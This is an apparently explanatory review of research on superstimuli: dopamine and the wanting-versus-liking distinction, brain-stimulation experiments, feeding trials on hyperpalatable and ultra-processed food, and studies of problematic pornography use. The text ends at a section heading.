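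Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. The researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats did not eat, drink or pursue any other reward on their own, but they still licked their lips normally when a sweet solution ran into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste, and then gaped at it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment.

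A rat's lip-licking is only indirect evidence of pleasure, which is why Robinson and Berridge put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the facial reaction. People can say what they enjoy, and their reports agree with the evidence from rats. Drugs that suppress dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want a reward, but not how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give sugar and milkshakes normal ratings for liking even when they are apathetic about getting them.

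Cocaine users can learn to prefer a dose that they can't tell from a placebo. In one experiment, users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave saline and the other gave a dose of cocaine so low that it produced no feelings and no measurable effect on the heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that both gave saline. But they pressed the cocaine button more often, and according to Fischman, who ran the study, many insisted that they had tried the two equally.

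In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated, spaced doses make a vulnerable person's dopamine system more reactive to the drug and its cues, sometimes for years after the last dose. Wanting can then grow while liking stays the same or declines. The wanting comes in spurts when a cue appears, so flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving on a long flight until landing is near. In Redish's account, by contrast, the drug's dopamine surge stays the same and only the learned value rises. Keiflin and Janak suggest that the two processes could work together, because a more reactive dopamine system would also produce a stronger teaching signal, which would raise the learned value faster.

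This kind of wanting is more than a reflex, since it can lead a person to plan a search for a stimulus that is out of sight. Robinson and Berridge object to theories that reduce addiction to habit, because a person who needs a drug has to raise money, find a seller and strike a bargain, often in new circumstances each day.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. Much of the evidence above that wanting can separate from enjoyment does come from drugs, lesions or disease. If that view is right, people will usually still enjoy a superstimulus they cannot stop pursuing when it is something they eat or look at rather than a drug.

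### Electrodes in rats and people

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University found a reward with no natural object. They noticed that rats kept returning to the place where they had received a current through an electrode in the brain. Olds and Milner then trained rats to press a lever for short pulses of current. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in eating and other drives, will press several thousand times an hour. They will cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, and will tolerate stronger shocks for the current than for food. When experimenters offered both food and stimulation for a limited time each day, some rats chose stimulation to the point of starvation.

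How long rats keep pressing depends on where the electrode is placed. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down sharply after four to eight hours. Even a one-second delay between the press and the pulse can weaken the drive, and a rat that has stopped pressing may need a free pulse to start again. Many animals that work to turn the current on will also work to turn it off, so intense pressing is poor evidence of continuous pleasure.

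The evidence from humans comes from a few patients, and ethicists have severely criticised the early experiments. The psychiatrist Robert Heath let some of his patients stimulate their own brains. One, known as B-19, reported in 1972 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth". He protested whenever the staff took the device away and pleaded to use it a few more times. He seems to have both wanted and liked the stimulation. But Redish notes that Heath had found in 1963 that patients did not always work hardest for the stimulation they called most pleasant.

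A case that doctors published in 1986 looks more like a compulsion. A woman who could stimulate her brain at home through an implanted electrode spent entire days doing it and neglected her family and her own hygiene. By the time her family stepped in, she had an open sore on her finger from adjusting the current so often. The few patients studied show that a person can organise a life around an input that resembles nothing in nature. They cannot show how most people would behave, because their electrodes were in different places and they all had illnesses that had led to surgery.

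### Through the senses or directly

A sweet drink can affect behaviour only by way of the tongue, the gut and the drinker's expectations, and each of these can limit its effect. The drinker gets full, or tires of the taste, or comes to expect it. An electrode or a dose of cocaine skips some or all of those stages. (Even the electrode is less direct than it sounds, since in the usual sites it seems to excite other nerve fibres first, and these then activate the dopamine cells. But Keiflin and Janak report that rodents will also work at high rates to switch on the dopamine cells themselves.)

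In the equations, a superstimulus that arrives through the senses has a large reward r and no D. Its value levels off, but can still be high. If one food gives a reward of 3 and other foods give 1, its value will settle at 3, and a learner that chooses in proportion to value will pick it over one of the others three times out of four. A superstimulus can therefore crowd out ordinary rewards even though its value doesn't keep growing.

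Runaway learning may not require a drug. *Disordered gambling* objects that Redish's 2004 model seems to limit addiction to drugs, although gamblers appear to learn in comparable ways. Unpredictable payouts alone do not explain runaway learning, even though they keep producing prediction errors. If a machine pays out 10 on one play in ten, its learned value should settle around 1, where the rare large positive errors balance the frequent small negative ones.

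Redish and his colleagues proposed in 2007 that gamblers learn differently from wins and losses. Their simulated gamblers learned from a win that the game was valuable, but took a loss as a sign that they had been in a different situation. A gambler who treated every loss this way would never lower their estimate of the game's value, which would climb towards 10, the size of a win, although the game paid back only 1 on average.

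## Hyperpalatable food and overeating

Researchers have tested food more thoroughly than any other candidate for a human superstimulus. They can randomly assign people to diets, feed them for weeks and weigh their leftovers. Food is also a useful contrast to cocaine because it acts through the mouth and gut, and its learned value should level off.

Most of these experiments test only whether people respond more strongly to food in front of them. The researchers choose the menu and bring the meals, so participants don't have to look for the food or work out how to make it. A few studies give hints about seeking and making food by measuring what people bid for a snack, what they crave and which diets they abandon.

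### A definition in numbers

For years researchers identified tempting foods by labels such as "fast food" or "dessert". Such labels include a burger chain's salads but miss trail mix with chocolate. Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan (2019), in *Hyper-Palatable Foods*, replaced the labels with nutrient thresholds. They calculated the fat, sugar, starch and sodium in 75 solid foods that earlier studies had described as especially palatable, then based the thresholds on the lowest levels within each cluster of similar foods. Three combinations of these nutrients covered 70 of the 75 foods. A food counts as hyperpalatable if it passes the thresholds for any one combination.

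The calculation uses 9 kilocalories (kcal, commonly called "calories") per gram of fat and 4 per gram of sugar or starch, and leaves out fibre. For example, 100 grams of salted crisps might contain 520 kcal, 32 grams of fat, 52 grams of carbohydrate (including 4 of fibre and 1 of sugar) and half a gram of sodium. Fat supplies 32 × 9 = 288 kcal, or 55 per cent of the total. Starch supplies (52 − 4 − 1) × 4 = 188 kcal, or 36 per cent.

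| Combination | Thresholds | The crisps | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | Over 25% of calories from fat, at least 0.30% sodium by weight | 55%, 0.50% | Yes |
| Fat and sugar | Over 20% of calories from fat, over 20% from sugar | 55%, under 1% | No |
| Starch and sodium | Over 40% of calories from starch, at least 0.20% sodium by weight | 36%, 0.50% | No |

The crisps qualify through fat and salt. Without the salt they would fail all three tests, as unsalted nuts and plain cream do.

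Of 7,757 foods in a database of what Americans eat, 62 per cent met at least one criterion for hyperpalatability. So did nearly half of the products labelled as reduced in fat, sugar, salt or calories. No raw fruit, meat or fish did. The criteria give some odd results. Chives and rocket count as hyperpalatable because they have so few calories that a trace of fat or sugar makes up a large share of the total, while gummy bears, which are mostly sugar, do not. The criteria don't apply to drinks.

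A bigger problem is that Fazzino and colleagues did not measure how much people ate. They worked from foods that other researchers already considered tempting, so their thresholds summarise expert opinion about which foods are hard to resist. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* calls the idea circular because it defines these foods by nutrient mixes linked to overeating, then uses their palatability to explain the overeating. That objection is fair when someone uses the label to explain overeating, but weaker when they use it to predict overeating, because researchers can test the prediction by raising the share of hyperpalatable food in a diet, holding other things steady, and measuring whether people eat more.

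### Why fat with carbohydrate is the suspect

The gut signals the energy in fat and carbohydrate to the brain along separate pathways. Natural foods are seldom rich in both. Dana Small, a professor of psychiatry at Yale who studies these signals, told Hathaway (2018) that breast milk is the only exception. If so, a doughnut or a bowl of ice cream resembles the striped red rod that gull chicks peck at, because each combines features that rarely occurred together in the conditions that shaped the responses to them.

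Experiments on rodents fit this idea. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that rodents keep their weight steady with unlimited access to fat alone or carbohydrate alone, but quickly gain weight when they have both. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, rats that already had all the chow they wanted ate a mixture of fat and carbohydrate about as eagerly as potato chips, but neither ingredient had that effect by itself.

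In *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018) had people in a brain scanner bid against a computer for snacks that contained mostly fat, mostly carbohydrate or a mixture. People bid more for the mixtures, even though the researchers had chosen snacks that were equally familiar, equally liked and equal in calories. Activity in the dorsal striatum, a brain region involved in reward, was associated with the extra value.

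The participants were willing to pay extra for food they did not say they liked more, which looks like a mild form of wanting without liking. This wanting may also be learned. A picture of a biscuit contains no calories, so the bid must depend on the effects of biscuits eaten before, including digestive signals that the eater never notices.

A repeat of the auction in the United States gave less clear results. In *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight* (2021), Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues asked 60 people to bid up to five dollars for 120-kcal portions of American snacks. The 30 participants of healthy weight bid more for mixtures than for carbohydrate snacks, but their bids for mixtures and fatty snacks did not differ reliably, so the fat alone could explain the result. The 30 with overweight or obesity showed no significant preference for mixtures over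 either. Perszyk and colleagues suggest that years of eating processed food may blunt the gut's signals. This is possible, but the study tested people only once, so it cannot show whether the blunting came before or after the weight gain.

Both auctions also compared snacks with other snacks. Showing that a mixture is supernormal in the strict sense would require comparing it with the kind of food that shaped the appetite, such as fruit, nuts or meat. The theory also does not quite match Fazzino and colleagues' thresholds. Unsalted crisps combine fat and starch, like the mixtures in the auctions, yet none of the three rules covers them.

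### Five hundred extra calories

The best-known feeding trial tested processing, which overlaps with hyperpalatability but is distinct from it. Brazilian researchers devised the Nova classification, which sorts foods into four groups by how and why they are processed. The last group, ultra-processed food, consists of industrial formulations of extracted ingredients and additives, and includes sweets, mass-produced bread and most breakfast cereals. *Nutrients or processing?* found that 47 per cent of items in a British survey of foods were hyperpalatable, and that four-fifths of those were ultra-processed. The rest included foods that people could cook at home.

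For *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) admitted 20 adults to a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on unprocessed food, in random order. Both diets offered the same number of calories, about twice what each person needed, and nearly equal amounts of sugar, fat, fibre and salt. Participants could eat as much or as little as they liked.

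The trial's participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 on the other. The result is strong for a trial of this size. It is hard to attribute to better taste, because participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. Their ratings of hunger and fullness did not differ either.

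Two other differences look more important. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals contained 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed ones 1.06, so a 400-gram plate held about 780 kcal if the food was ultra-processed and 420 if it was not. The researchers had matched the diets for calories per gram only by counting drinks, which they used to carry added fibre. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 7 grams a minute, perhaps because the food was softer. Fast eaters swallow more before the gut signals that it is full.

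A third possible explanation is protein. People ate almost exactly the same amount of it on both diets, and the ultra-processed diet contained slightly less per calorie, so they may have kept eating until they had enough protein. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could account for at most half the extra calories.

None of these explanations requires a superstimulus, since people may take in more calories from soft, dense food before they feel full. If that accounts for most of the extra intake, the trial is poor evidence that people find such food more attractive than anything in nature.

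The eating did not escalate either. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, although the gap between the diets was still 459 kcal in the second week. Snacks were always available, but participants did not eat significantly more of them on either diet, and the extra calories came from meals. This looks nothing like the runaway increase in value that Redish once proposed for cocaine, although two weeks on familiar foods is too short a test to rule out slow changes.

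People also seem to keep some ability to regulate what they eat. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* reanalysed Hall and colleagues' data and found that people on the unprocessed diet ate more food by weight but took in fewer calories, because they favoured fruit, vegetables and other foods with few calories per gram. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a separate analysis of the same meals, found that people showed some sensitivity to calories in calorie-rich meals.

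### Separating taste, density and speed

In a small Japanese trial, nine men ate 813 kcal more a day on an ultra-processed diet than on a less processed one. Nestle (2024) notes that the researchers attributed this to less chewing. But the diets also differed in fibre, and each lasted only a week.

*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) isolated eating speed much better. It gave 41 adults in the Netherlands two diets that were both about 95 per cent ultra-processed, one with textures that people eat quickly and the other with textures that take more chewing. The diets matched in portion size, calories per gram and how much people liked the food. Over two weeks, participants ate 369 kcal a day less on the slower diet, and the difference did not fade. The slower diet had less fat and more protein, which complicates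 the comparison, though Forde and colleagues found that neither liking nor the nutrients people ate explained the result. Texture alone may therefore produce a difference in intake not far short of the one in Hall and colleagues' trial.

Hall's team designed a second trial to pull apart the other two suspects, calories per gram and hyperpalatable food. In his slides, Hall (2024) set out four diets:

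| Diet | Energy from hyperpalatable food | Calories per gram, without drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 53% | 0.99 |
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 74% | 1.95 |
| Ultra-processed, dense but less hyperpalatable | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 55% | 1.01 |

People should eat more on the second diet than on the third if the share of hyperpalatable food matters, and more on the third than on the fourth if density matters. In an early result that Nestle reported from a talk by Hall, people ate about 1,000 kcal a day more on the diet high in both than on the minimally processed one. This cannot settle either question, because those two diets differ in every factor being tested. The trial enrolled 66 people, according to BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, and ended in August 2025. That October, Hall told The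 Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that his team was still analysing the data.

The first column of figures shows that over half the energy in the minimally processed diet came from food that passes the hyperpalatability thresholds, although Hall's team designed that diet to be low in hyperpalatable food. A category this wide can hardly include only foods that overwhelm human appetite.

### When the processed diet is a healthy one

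UPDATE, the longest of these trials, compared ultra-processed and minimally processed diets that both followed British dietary guidelines. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, delivered free food to the homes of 55 adults in England who were overweight or obese and got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. Each person was to spend eight weeks on each diet and could again eat as much as they wanted.

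Participants lost weight on both diets, by 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed diet and 2.06 per cent on the other. So people do not necessarily gain weight on a menu of packaged cereals and ready meals, even when they are offered more than they need. But the participants had been eating worse before the trial, so it does not show that someone who now eats little ultra-processed food could switch to it without harm.

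Participants in UPDATE also rated their ability to control cravings on a 100-point scale. Their ratings rose by 24 points on the minimally processed diet and 12 on the ultra-processed one. They also found it easier to resist a food they had named as a weakness. Cravings eased more on the diet that led to greater weight loss, even though losing weight usually makes people hungrier.

On the other hand, ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one. This is the closest any of these trials comes to showing people choosing between the two diets. Participants rated the minimally processed food lower for flavour, which fits the idea that they missed a stronger stimulus. But they also rated it lower for delivery and preparation, and most of them worked at a hospital, some on night shifts, so they may simply have wanted a dinner that needed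 no cooking.

Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, complains that commentators ignored the dropouts and described the smaller weight loss as "excess consumption", though participants did not gain weight on average. He also objects that the NIH trial compared different dishes, such as ravioli with baked cod, so processing was not the only difference. This problem was worse in a Copenhagen trial, where the ultra-processed diet contained 51 grams of added sugar per 1,000 kcal, against 2.5 in the unprocessed diet, and about a quarter as much fibre. Louie is right that these trials don't isolate processing as the cause. That matters less for the question of superstimuli, since a food's softness, density and flavour are all part of the stimulus, but it means that nobody can yet identify which properties act as the cue.

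A 2026 trial in *Nature Metabolism* compared more closely matched foods. *Even when calories and nutrients match* (Dolan, 2026) reports that adults in the trial ate an ultra-processed meal and a whole-food meal matched on a dozen nutritional measures. The ultra-processed meal raised insulin substantially more, and the metabolic differences correlated with how people's brains responded to pictures of food. If the brain learns the value of food partly from its effects after swallowing, processing could change what the brain learns even when the listed nutrients stay the same. The trial measured metabolism after a set meal and didn't test whether people would eat more of one meal than the other.

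### Is it an addiction?

In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the common belief that food rich in fat and sugar releases dopamine much as a drug does. They used the scanning method that researchers use for drugs of abuse, injecting a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine released in the brain pushes some of the tracer off the receptors, so weaker binding means more dopamine. Stimulant drugs reduce the binding by about 10 to 20 per cent.

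Fifty adults had one scan after fasting overnight and another after drinking a 418 kcal vanilla milkshake. On average, the binding did not change. Individual responses varied widely and were not correlated with body fat. People whose binding changed in the expected direction found the milkshake more pleasant than the others did (73 against 48 on a 100-point scale) and wanted more of it. People with larger responses also tended to eat more chocolate chip cookies at a later buffet, but that link was weak and came from an exploratory search through several brain regions.

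*Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023), a pilot study, had found a response. Darcey and colleagues suspect that earlier positive results came from small samples. But their own method can miss a small release, and they excluded anyone with a history of disordered eating, who might respond most. They also point out that nicotine, which few people doubt is addictive, lowers the binding by only about 5 per cent, and that some studies detect no effect. The scans are therefore evidence against the claim that a milkshake acts on dopamine like cocaine, but they do not settle whether some people eat compulsively.

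That second question depends on behaviour. The Yale Food Addiction Scale is a questionnaire that applies criteria psychiatrists developed for drug addiction, such as failed attempts to cut down and continued use despite harm, to eating. Darcey and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14 per cent of adults in non-clinical samples meet its definition of food addiction. The DSM-5, psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, includes binge eating disorder but not food addiction. Many people who qualify for one also qualify for the other, so critics doubt that the new label adds anything.

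Supporters also disagree about what the addictive substance would be. *The battle over “food addiction”* argues that fat is rewarding in this way only when people eat it with carbohydrate, and notes that people on diets high in fat but very low in carbohydrate tend to eat less. Fazzino and colleagues include salt in two of their three combinations. A smoker's dependence centres on nicotine, whereas a binge eater may have trouble with a whole class of foods and cannot give up eating.

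The diagnosis seems useful for describing a minority who plan around food, hide it or go out late at night to buy it. These people do search for a stimulus that is out of sight. The diagnosis is much weaker as an explanation of why whole populations have gained weight, because ordinary volunteers in the feeding trials overate even though they had no such symptoms and did not report liking the food more.

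### How a company finds the recipe

A manufacturer doesn't need a theory of appetite to make a food that people overeat. It needs a way to vary a recipe and a measure of how people respond. Developers make several versions that differ in sugar, fat, salt or texture, and a panel of tasters scores them. Suppose a panel gives a yogurt 6.0 out of 9 with 8 per cent sugar, 7.0 with 10 per cent and 6.4 with 12 per cent. A smooth curve (a parabola) through the three scores peaks at

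10 + 2 × (6.4 − 6.0) / [2 × (2 × 7.0 − 6.0 − 6.4)] = 10.25 per cent

so the developer has found a better recipe than any the panel tasted. Repeating this with other ingredients moves the product step by step towards whatever the tasters prefer, including combinations that no cook would have tried.

Tasting panels mostly measure how much people like a food over a few mouthfuls, while sales data record which products they buy again. A company that drops slow sellers and reformulates the rest will gradually favour foods that people keep buying, but taste is only one reason they do so. Price is another. In Hall and colleagues' study, the ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day cost about $106 a week for ultra-processed meals and $151 for unprocessed ones. Processed food also keeps longer and needs less preparation, so its success in shops is poor evidence of how strongly it acts on appetite.

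Outsiders know little about the formulas that this process has produced. Fazzino and colleagues had to infer their thresholds because the industry's own figures were "virtually unknown to the scientific community". *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* (Jun, Knowles and Fazzino, 2025) found that hyperpalatable items across 17 countries exceeded those thresholds by 70 to 229 per cent. That fits a search for stronger mixtures, but the thresholds mark the lowest values in a group of tempting foods, so the average was always likely to be well above them.

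The person who buys the crisps did not have to search for the recipe. Thousands of other people's choices shaped it, and the buyer may not know which feature makes the crisps hard to stop eating. Buying them again shows that a person will return to a superstimulus once someone else has found it and made it easy to buy, which is much easier than inventing one.

Home cooking can also produce hyperpalatable food. Fazzino and colleagues grouped their database into 478 basic foods, such as a chicken leg, and found that 81 per cent had at least one preparation that passed the thresholds for hyperpalatability. Anyone who fries potatoes in butter and salts them to taste is adjusting a stimulus to suit their own response. But a home cook has only a few ingredients and one or two tasters, and usually stops adjusting once the meal is ready.

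## Pornography and compulsive use

Pornography is a decoy, like a cardboard gull's head, because it shows the viewer a willing partner who isn't there. A doughnut, by contrast, still supplies the energy that made a taste for sugar and fat useful. Pornography is a superstimulus only if people respond to it more strongly than to a real partner.

The argument that pornographic images act as supernormal stimuli has two parts. First, they cause arousal without a partner, and so without courtship or the risk of refusal. Second, arousal normally fades as a sexual stimulus becomes familiar, but the internet provides so many new images that a viewer can keep it from fading.

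The review *Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions?* proposes that internet pornography is a superstimulus. It cites evidence that video is more arousing than other pornography or fantasy, that new material is more arousing than familiar material, and that people respond more to material they choose themselves than to a researcher's selection. This evidence can't show that pornography is a superstimulus, because it all compares one kind of pornography or fantasy with another, not with a real partner.

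### What novelty does

A male rat that has mated with one female until he loses interest will often start again if an experimenter introduces a second receptive female. Biologists call this the Coolidge effect. *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0* notes that it would be adaptive in species whose males can reproduce faster than females. Gary Wilson popularized the idea in a 2012 TEDx talk, arguing that the "unending novelty" of pornography could be addictive and spoil men's enjoyment of real relationships. The talk had over 14 million views when that study appeared.

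A new female gives the rat a real chance to father more young, but a new face on a screen is only a cue for that chance. People do respond to that cue in the laboratory. *Auditory Cues Alter the Magnitude and Valence of Subjective Sexual Arousal* cites experiments in which both men and women became less aroused when researchers repeated a sexual stimulus, and became more aroused again when the stimulus or its context changed unexpectedly.

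A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each repeat of a film produces 80 per cent of the arousal that the previous showing did, and count the first showing as 1. The tenth showing then produces only 0.13, and all ten together produce

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 4.5

If ten new films each produce a full response, the total is 10. Novelty more than doubles the total, although no film produces a stronger response than the first. On this version of the hypothesis, no single image has to be supernormal. The supply lies outside the shaping range, because no human ancestor met hundreds of apparently willing strangers in an evening.

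Session lengths seem to support this, but only weakly. In a small diary study, *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation*, participants recorded 162 episodes of pornography use, the longest lasting 500 minutes. The longest of 26 episodes of masturbation without pornography lasted 30 minutes, and the longest of 13 episodes of intercourse lasted 90. Only 15 of the pornography episodes ran past 100 minutes. If intercourse lasted that long equally often, 13 episodes would include about one such case, so finding none is little evidence of a difference.

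People who use pornography compulsively may be especially drawn to novelty. In *Novelty, conditioning and attentional bias to sexual rewards*, people with compulsive sexual behaviour preferred new sexual images, and activity in one region of their brains declined faster when an image was repeated. They scored no higher than other people on general sensation-seeking. The faster decline might result from years of watching pornography, or might have preceded it.

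A planned experiment should give a clearer answer about novelty. According to the protocol *Sexual Well-Being of Young People in Times of Widespread Pornography Use*, researchers will show 160 men the same one-minute erotic film ten times, and also a compilation of short, varied clips. Half the men have erection problems, and half of each group watch a lot of pornography. If heavy viewers tire of the repeated film sooner and depend more on the varied clips, that would fit the hypothesis, but it would not show whether the heavy viewing or this pattern of response came first.

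### How many people lose control

Most pornography users report no serious problems. *The Pornography “Rebooting” Experience* cites national surveys of how many people use it. In Australia, 76 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women had used pornography in the past year. In the United States, 47 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women used it at least monthly.

The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, the ICD-11, includes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, which covers pornography use and other sexual behaviour. People with the disorder repeatedly fail to control sexual urges, and this causes them marked distress or damages their work, health or relationships. They often try and fail to cut down, and get little or no satisfaction from the behaviour, a pattern that resembles wanting without liking. The DSM-5 left out a similar diagnosis, hypersexual disorder.

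The International Sex Survey, the largest study of how common such problems are, questioned 82,243 people in 42 countries in 2021 and 2022. *Problematic pornography use across countries, genders, and sexual orientations* (2024) found that 3.2 per cent were at risk of problematic pornography use on its main questionnaire. Estimates ran as high as 16.6 per cent, depending on the measure. Of those at risk, at most a tenth had ever sought treatment, and another 21 to 37 per cent had wanted it but not sought it, for reasons such as cost.

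Bőthe, Koós and colleagues (2023), in *Compulsive sexual behavior disorder in 42 countries*, used the same survey to estimate the risk of the broader disorder, and found 4.8 per cent of participants to be at high risk. National figures ranged from 1.6 per cent in Portugal to 16.7 per cent in Algeria, but the Algerian figure represents four people out of 24. The participants were volunteers recruited through advertisements, mostly on news websites, and three-quarters had been to university or college. People with a particular interest in sex, or worries about it, may have been more likely to take part. A high questionnaire score is also not a diagnosis, which requires a clinician.

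Different questions also identify different people. *Symptom-based and self-identified pornography involvement* (Széll, Pócs and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2018 survey of 8,705 Hungarian adults. Of these, 4.8 per cent met the criteria for a disorder on a ten-symptom checklist, and 3.1 per cent called themselves addicted to pornography. Nearly two-thirds of those who met the criteria did not call themselves addicted, and 44 per cent of those who called themselves addicted did not meet the criteria. A few per cent is a reasonable estimate of how many people have serious difficulty, but surveys do not all identify the same people.

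### Whether the brain responds as it does to a drug

In *Neural Correlates of Sexual Cue Reactivity*, Voon, Mole and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 19 men who used online pornography compulsively and 19 who did not while the men watched nine-second clips. Sexually explicit clips produced more activity in the compulsive group in three regions, chosen in advance, that also respond to drug cues in people with addictions. Across the whole brain, no overall differences between the groups remained significant after statistical correction.

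The compulsive group reported a greater increase in desire from the explicit clips than the other men did, but did not rate the clips significantly higher for liking. Voon and colleagues interpreted this as a separation between wanting and liking, as in drug addiction. However, the separation was not clean, because the difference in liking was close to significance (p = 0.08) and the compulsive group did like the milder erotic clips more. They also watched about 13 hours of pornography a week, compared with less than two for the others, so the scan results may reflect heavy use more than loss of control.

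*The Proof of the Pudding Is in the Tasting* describes a later experiment on men seeking treatment. Their ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, responded more strongly than other men's to a cue that an erotic picture was coming, but not to the picture itself, or to money and its cues. This result fits Robinson and Berridge's theory of wanting.

*Persistent appetitive memory in problematic pornography users* (Kampa, Krikova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such learning lasts. The researchers taught 23 men with problematic use and 35 other male users that one geometric shape was followed by pornographic pictures, another by gaming pictures, a third by money and a fourth by nothing. They then stopped showing the pictures, and brought the men back about a week later. The problem users still responded more strongly than the others to the pornography shape in a brain region that tracks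 value. Kampa and colleagues conclude that problematic use is a behavioural addiction. But during the original training, the problem users' ventral striatum had responded more strongly to all four shapes, including the one followed by nothing, which suggests that part of the difference between the groups has little to do with pornography.

Other researchers have found weaker responses. In *Modulation of late positive potentials by sexual images in problem users* (2015), Prause, Steele and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 122 people, some of whom reported problems with pornography use. They reasoned that if problem use were like other addictions, sexual images should produce an enhanced response in problem users, but the response was reduced. A published reply, *Decreased LPP for sexual images in problematic pornography users* (2016), argued that a reduced response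 could also fit some models of addiction.

Gola and Draps (2018), in *Ventral Striatal Reactivity in Compulsive Sexual Behaviors*, explain that one theory of addiction predicts a stronger striatal response before the reward and another predicts a weaker one. If that defence counts either result as a sign of addiction, a scan can't provide evidence against it. To make the scan a real test, the researchers would have to choose one theory before collecting the data.

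More recent evidence is still mixed. In *Are frequent porn users more sensitive to sexual cues?*, Dolan (2025) reports that people who often watched pornography, or often engaged in other solitary sexual activity, showed weaker bodily arousal in response to a signal that sexual images were coming. They still found the images pleasant. The participants were frequent users who had not necessarily lost control of their use, so the result doesn't directly contradict the scans of men in treatment, but it makes it harder to argue that heavy use by itself sensitises people to cues.

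### Disapproval and feeling addicted

Some people who say they are addicted to pornography may be distressed mainly because they think it is wrong. Grubbs, Perry and colleagues, in *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, combined earlier studies and found that the problems users reported correlated 0.58 with their moral disapproval of pornography and 0.27 with how much they used. Squaring these correlations shows that disapproval alone could account for about 34 per cent of the variation in reported problems, and use alone for about 7 per cent. In one study that followed people for a year, disapproval at the start predicted later problems, but daily use did not.

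Self-reported addiction is unreliable evidence that pornography overpowers people. A devout man who watches it once a month and feels he has failed to stop may report a compulsion, even though it takes up very little of his time. For this reason, the draft ICD-11 diagnosis excluded distress that comes from moral disapproval.

However, the size of the gap depends partly on the questionnaire. Much of the evidence that Grubbs and colleagues combined came from a scale that gives weight to guilt and shame, which people who disapprove of pornography are bound to feel more. In two of their samples that included people seeking treatment, use and problems correlated more strongly, at 0.41 and 0.45.

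Later studies found a smaller role for disapproval. *Psychological correlates of problematic pornography use* (Sheikhi, Mohammadkhani and Akbari, 2026) pooled 111 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between disapproval and problematic use, compared with 0.54 for craving. The results for disapproval varied so much that a new study could plausibly find almost any correlation, positive or negative. *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use* (Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues, including Grubbs, 2026) analysed 66,994 people from the International Sex Survey. People's problems with pornography were moderately to strongly related to how often they used it, but only weakly to religiosity. The link between frequency of use and problems was stronger among people who disapproved more.

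Disapproval therefore inflates some reports of addiction, but it can't explain them all. *Identification and comprehensive characterization of moral disapproval and behavioral dysregulation-based pornography-use profiles* (2025) found two groups at increased risk in the same survey, and one of them did not disapprove of pornography. In the Hungarian survey, religious people were more likely to meet the criteria on the symptom checklist but no more likely to call themselves addicted, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if moral disapproval explained the reports.

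### Whether it replaces sex with a partner

Bőthe and colleagues' survey shows almost no sign that heavy pornography users have less sex with other people. They should have less if pornography captures the sexual drive much as a giant dummy egg captures a gull's drive to incubate, because a gull sitting on the dummy isn't incubating its own eggs. The correlation between pornography use and frequency of sex was −0.04, and among people with partners, the correlation with frequency of sex with that partner was practically zero. Pornography use was closely tied to masturbation, with a correlation of 0.69.

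A correlation near zero can hide two effects that cancel out. People with a strong sex drive may have more sex and watch more pornography, even if pornography replaces some of the sex they would otherwise have had. People may also turn to pornography because they have no partner or because their relationship is going badly. Surveys of satisfaction have the same weakness, and their results differ. *The Potential Associations of Pornography Use with Sexual Dysfunctions* cites a survey of 217 couples in which more pornography use was associated with lower sexual satisfaction in men but not women, and another of 296 people that found no link.

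Following people over time would show which change came first, but not whether it caused the other, since a couple's quarrels could lead to more pornography and then to less sex. The year-long study that Grubbs and colleagues describe does not help here, because it measured whether people felt they had a problem.

There is more reason to suspect substitution among people who use pornography compulsively. Of the 19 men Voon and colleagues studied, 11 said that heavy use had reduced their desire or erections with women, but not with pornography. We would expect this if pornography had displaced sex with partners, but a man who was anxious about sex with a partner might report the same thing, and he would already have had a reason to prefer pornography.

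### From watching to searching

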